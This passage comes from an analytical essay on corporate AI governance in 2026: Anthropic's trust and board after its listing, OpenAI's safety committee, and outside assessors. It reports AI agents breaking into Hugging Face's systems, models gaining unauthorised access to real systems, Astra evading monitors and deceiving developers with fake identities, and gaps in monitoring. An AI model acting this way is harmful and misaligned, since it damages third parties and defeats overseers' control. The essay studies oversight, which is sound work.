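The trust was slow to replace trustees who left. The 2024 post criticized it for not replacing Matheny and Christiano, whose departures had left three trustees out of five. The trust was down to three again in the autumn of 2026, before Stubbs joined, and one place was still empty when Anthropic went public. Trustees elect new colleagues by majority vote, so when there are only three, two people can choose the next one.

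Cuéllar's departure raises a question about trustees' independence. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but his move shows that the ban on owning shares does not stop trustees from later joining the executives they oversaw.

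The trust has also lost its best-known specialist in AI safety, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on the subject, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less if the trustees only have to judge people, but they must still be able to tell whether a candidate understands the risks.

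The trust has mostly chosen experienced business leaders for the board. They include Jay Kreps, who joined around 2024; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. On 14 April 2026 the trust added Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

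This was within the four-year limit Anthropic had set in 2023, but probably later than the trust could have done it. Under the charter, the trust would gain the right to a majority eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came first. A commenter on the 2024 post noted that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November of that year. Unless the board was slow to make its determination, the trust had the right to a majority by July 2025 and took at least another nine months to use it.

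The trust's majority lasted no more than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, including one over a release, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by filling Kreps's seat, but it was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

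### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The trust kept its right to choose four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders received a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which is enough to elect the other three directors regardless of how public shareholders vote.

The trust's control of one of its four seats is also conditional. If the trust appoints this "designated" director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats, the same number as the founders. In a dispute, the employees could decide whether the trust gets its majority.

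Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls the board. The trust's power thus helped give an executive a say over one of the trust's appointments. How much this matters depends on who else is on the committee, since one member may not be able to withhold approval alone.

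The employees could take either side. They may care a great deal about safety, and some joined Anthropic for that reason. But many employees at AI companies own shares, and OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023. If the trustees wanted a director who would stand up to Anthropic's founders, they would have to persuade people who work for those founders.

The founders may also be able to change the trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting them overrule the trust if the employees agree. The designers had defended the failsafe as a protection for investors. If Mowshowitz is right, it now mainly helps the company's managers and staff, whom the trust is supposed to check. The argument that the trust is powerless against large stockholders therefore applies less to outside investors now and more to the founders.

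The founders' advantage may not last. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Even before then, the founders can direct their share of the votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

### A power used without a known conflict

There is no public record of the trust, or the directors it chose, opposing Anthropic's management on anything in 2026, though they may have disagreed in private. They had several occasions to object, including the stock market listing and three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

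The appointments show that Anthropic kept an important promise by giving outsiders the right to choose most of its directors, and that the outsiders used that right. But no appointment is known to have gone against the executives' wishes, and they may have been happy with every choice. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Narasimhan, Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs, although such welcomes are standard in press releases.

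The lack of conflict could mean that the executives avoid decisions they expect the trustees to oppose. But the trustees may also have picked directors who already agree with the executives, or they may be avoiding disputes they expect to lose. Anthropic's leaders also say they care about safety, so there may have been little to disagree about.

A year without a public clash hardly helps us choose between these explanations, because clashes would be rare even if the trust were strong. Suppose the trust is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong trust would clash with management in public one year in ten and a weak one, one year in fifty. After a quiet year, the chance that the trust is weak rises from 50% to just 52%.

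The seat that Kreps left is more informative. The trustees let at least five months pass without filling it, which suggests they were not expecting a conflict with the executives. If they had expected to need their majority, they would probably have hurried to restore it, especially with a listing approaching. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, or trusted the other directors enough not to count votes.

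## 2026: the OpenAI committee's power in use

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed the company's models, whereas Anthropic's trustees have had no known clash with its executives. On 12 May 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which had delayed models too. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted his testimony in a September review of how well OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

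### What the two delays prove

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that a formal power to stop an AI release can work. OpenAI's executives presumably wanted to release both models, the committee objected, and the releases came later than planned. Kolter testified under oath, but his testimony also helped OpenAI, because a safety committee that holds back products is a good answer to Musk's charges.

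The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait that let a competitor launch first would each count as one delay, but only the second would show that the committee can impose a delay that seriously hurts OpenAI.

It would also help to know when the delays happened. The committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, but the attorneys general did not require OpenAI to put the committee's approval right into a contract until October 2025. If both delays came before then, the executives complied without pressure from that contract, and the states deserve little credit for their compliance.

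The executives may have accepted the delays because they thought the committee was right, or because they did not want a dispute while two attorneys general were watching. The delays may also have been too short to fight over. In the bargaining model of Altman's dismissal, a delay stands because few employees would quit over it, and OpenAI's staff had even less reason to revolt over a delay the public never heard about. Less encouragingly, the committee may have objected only when it expected the executives to agree.

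The delays caused by requests for information may be better evidence of the committee's influence than the two formal delays. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who knows little can withhold consent until it sees evidence it can check, and Kolter's committee seems to have done something similar. Executives can also accept a request for data more easily than a refusal, because the committee may still say yes. But some of these delays may have happened only because it took time to find a document.

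### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI said the model driving the intrusion was internal and had never been on the market, according to The Next Web (2026). The committee therefore had no release to halt.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests. In May its staff noticed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were communicating with one another when they should have been isolated, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June the employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests.

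Managers could not have told the committee about the attack before they noticed it themselves. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the breach. The managers could have reported the earlier warning signs, but Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether they did.

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Altman asking when the committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company or its board had ever rejected one of the committee's recommendations. Blumenthal wanted answers by 24 September. His letter described the committee as a body that makes recommendations to the board. That description was accurate in May 2024 but omits the powers the committee has gained since.

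When OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, it said the committee would oversee its investigation. The company published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Overseeing an investigation is useful, but it differs from deciding whether a risky test should go ahead.

### Does the committee's power cover training and testing?

On paper, the committee probably oversees both model development and deployment. The 2025 agreement with California mentions both, although it explicitly lets the committee halt only releases. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". If its oversight does include development, the committee could have reviewed the decision to resume the hacking tests on 7 July.

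In practice, the committee has a much better opportunity to intervene at a release than during training and testing. A launch has a date, a package of test results and executives who need an answer. Training and testing involve many small decisions, often made within hours by people who may not realise that a decision is important. Part-time directors can't approve each one. They could require managers to stop certain tests after a serious warning sign and get the committee's consent before restarting, but someone would still have to recognise the sign.

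OpenAI's own safeguards had the same gap. They protected customers' use of its models better than the company's own use. Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented it. But the software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct was not running during the evaluation.

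OpenAI's written rules may make this imbalance worse. Its Preparedness Framework, the main policy for deciding whether a model is safe, covers models used inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, but it applies largely to models offered to outsiders. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, OpenAI can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of this newer framework. Not For Private Gain therefore doubts that OpenAI is equally committed to promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

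Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators against treating the incident mainly as a story about rogue models. They think this draws attention away from management's decisions and could help the company's legal defence. Their point also applies to the committee, which cannot directly control what a model does but could question the employees who chose to continue the tests.

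### Who made the decisions about Astra?

After the incident, OpenAI made several decisions about its next main model, Astra. The committee may have taken part in all of them, but company staff announced and explained each one.

| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it publicly | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, as a company decision | None disclosed |
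| Restart a large training run on 28 August | OpenAI, as a company decision | None disclosed |
| Release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | OpenAI, as a company decision | None disclosed, although the 2025 agreement gives it an approval right |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems | None disclosed |

During the first pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter security requirements for them. This was a real restriction on research, and in its account OpenAI attributes it to "we", without mentioning the committee.

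The release of GPT-6 Astra is the most revealing of these decisions because it should have required the committee's consent. OpenAI had announced two days earlier that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Launching such a model is clearly a safety and security matter, so the committee must have approved the launch or at least let it pass, unless OpenAI ignored the contract or reads it very narrowly.

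The committee would have had good reasons to approve. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead, without the safeguards on its public products. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests. With 100 tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

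There were also reasons to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Its written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released such a model only weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked another company.

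OpenAI answered in the safety overview that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. The company had also begun monitoring every customer task in which Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power.

OpenAI had not finished its rules for a model as capable as Astra. It had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version had no safeguards for that level. Just before the launch, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without making the update. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would update the framework and was slowing some training in the meantime. The committee therefore had to judge Astra's safeguards without a finished standard, although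 the 2025 agreement gave it the power to insist on one first.

On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published less reassuring results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked some targets it had described as real. OpenAI and the institute used different tests, so both sets of results may be right. A committee that saw only the company's results would have had little reason to expect the institute's.

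### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1

OpenAI announced the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the new version was more persistent in completing tasks, which makes a model more useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson adds that the model scored poorly on safety tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

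News organisations disagreed about how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026), while CBS News reported that the company had chosen not to release the model (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up that one product but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the safety problems.

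The decision probably hurt OpenAI. It had planned to release the model in October and announced the change the day before its annual conference for software developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI was trying to impress investors, because markets had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI gave researchers' concerns as its reason, and the evidence fits that explanation well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after describing it as its most aligned model, the one most likely to behave as intended. Less than four weeks later, it held back a version that had done badly on alignment. The public was already alarmed in early September, so alarm alone had not stopped a launch.

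But the pressure on OpenAI also grew between the two decisions. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by accessing government websites without permission, and it again paused training of its most advanced models. Executives from the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason not to release a model that its own researchers distrusted.

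The two explanations are compatible. The test results gave OpenAI a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 in particular, and the scrutiny made ignoring those results riskier. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so he may not have wanted the release by then. If so, the executives and the committee did not clash, and the decision provides little evidence about the committee's power.

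The committee may still have influenced the result without issuing an order. Jain's team would have known that Kolter and his colleagues could refuse consent, and may have withdrawn a model it expected them to reject. This would be another case of anticipated reactions. The committee had also just gained a member who specialises in AI safety, Paul Christiano. OpenAI has not published the dates when the committee and the executives received the test results. Those dates would help show who acted first.

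Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that no private company should be making it. He credited OpenAI for holding the model back but wanted governments to assess new models, because competitors might not do the same. The SSC could not resolve this objection even if it worked perfectly, since it has no authority over Google, Meta or Anthropic.

### Has OpenAI kept its 2025 promises?

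Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It found clear compliance with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It found possible breaches of three and partial compliance with one. It could not judge another, and the deadlines for the last two had not yet passed.

The committee's power to halt releases was among the five clear successes, but the only evidence was Kolter's testimony. The committee's contractual approval right was among the eight that the campaign could only presume OpenAI was honouring, because the contract remains secret.

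One of the three possible breaches concerned a rule in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation that the company's directors must ignore profits on safety and security issues. The campaign thought the Hugging Face incident cast doubt on whether the company was following this rule. OpenAI could point to the training it paused after the incident and to the release of Astra, which it says it delayed to strengthen the safeguards. These steps show that the company sometimes accepts delays for safety, but not what its directors considered in June and July or whether anyone asked them.

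The other two possible breaches concerned the resources OpenAI gives the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors.

#### Staff for the committee

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on the Foundation's oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. The committee's part-time members apparently still lacked the full-time staff the campaign recommended in 2025.

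When Musk's trial turned to the Foundation's staff, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the Foundation's duty to check the company's work. Most safety researchers can reasonably work at the company, where the models are, and the committee can ask them for help. But if the committee relies on company employees to do the checking, it depends on the people it is supposed to oversee.

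Those employees may have become more cautious in October, when OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that studied the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, other employees might now hesitate to take bad news to a director.

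#### The second independent director

The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only the Foundation. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will not take part in the center's model evaluations or its work on OpenAI.

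Christiano improves the committee because he can judge technical evidence on its central question and because he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter is therefore no longer the only Foundation-only director at those meetings. If the committee's three other members from 2024 remain, two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board. But Christiano is also a part-time director, and the committee still needs staff.

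Campaigners who had complained to California's attorney general in May published the *OpenAI Report Card* in November. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. The campaigners thought Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The Foundation had presented the appointment as part of the structure agreed with the attorneys general, and said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

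The timing suggests that public pressure helped, but Christiano would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted good publicity. He takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and approving a dangerous model could damage his reputation. His resignation would also attract attention, which gives him some of the informal leverage Axon's board had in 2022.

#### Business ties

The Foundation added two other directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also joined the company's board. They run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them was D'Angelo, who joined the SSC in 2024. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.

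The *OpenAI Report Card* also drew attention to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Halting a release could hurt OpenAI's suppliers and customers as well as OpenAI, and directors with stakes in those businesses would share the loss. The shareholdings do not prove that any of the three put their own financial interests first.

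Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most directors are independent under a narrow definition. The agreement lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. OpenAI can therefore meet the requirement in a way that its critics reasonably think misses the requirement's purpose.

#### The annual report

OpenAI also promised to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain finished its review in early September. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it counts as "safety and security", how the committee had used its powers and what part it had played before the Hugging Face attack. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether it would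 keep its rights if the company went public.

More broadly, the report card criticized OpenAI for dissolving four teams that worked on safety or the company's mission over about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the incident to ask for stronger legal rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners replied that the company's own reforms were still voluntary.

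### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar promise, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI began to admit outside assessors in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would take part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

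The assessors have specific tasks and limited time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They will look at training and internal use as well as formal evaluations, so their work covers the period before release, when the Hugging Face incident happened. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

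Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have little reason to use this channel.

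OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get company statements about things they learn informally. Korbak, by then a former employee, thought OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the pilot because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises AI companies made in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

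The assessors could give the SSC some of the independent evidence it lacks. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deceptive behaviour, for example, Kolter and Christiano would have a specific reason to withhold consent until the company improved those tests. This would work best if the assessors could report their findings to the committee before a launch, without waiting for managers' approval.

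OpenAI can remove confidential information before the assessors publish their findings. But it has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should be able to learn whether OpenAI denied the assessors access to something important.
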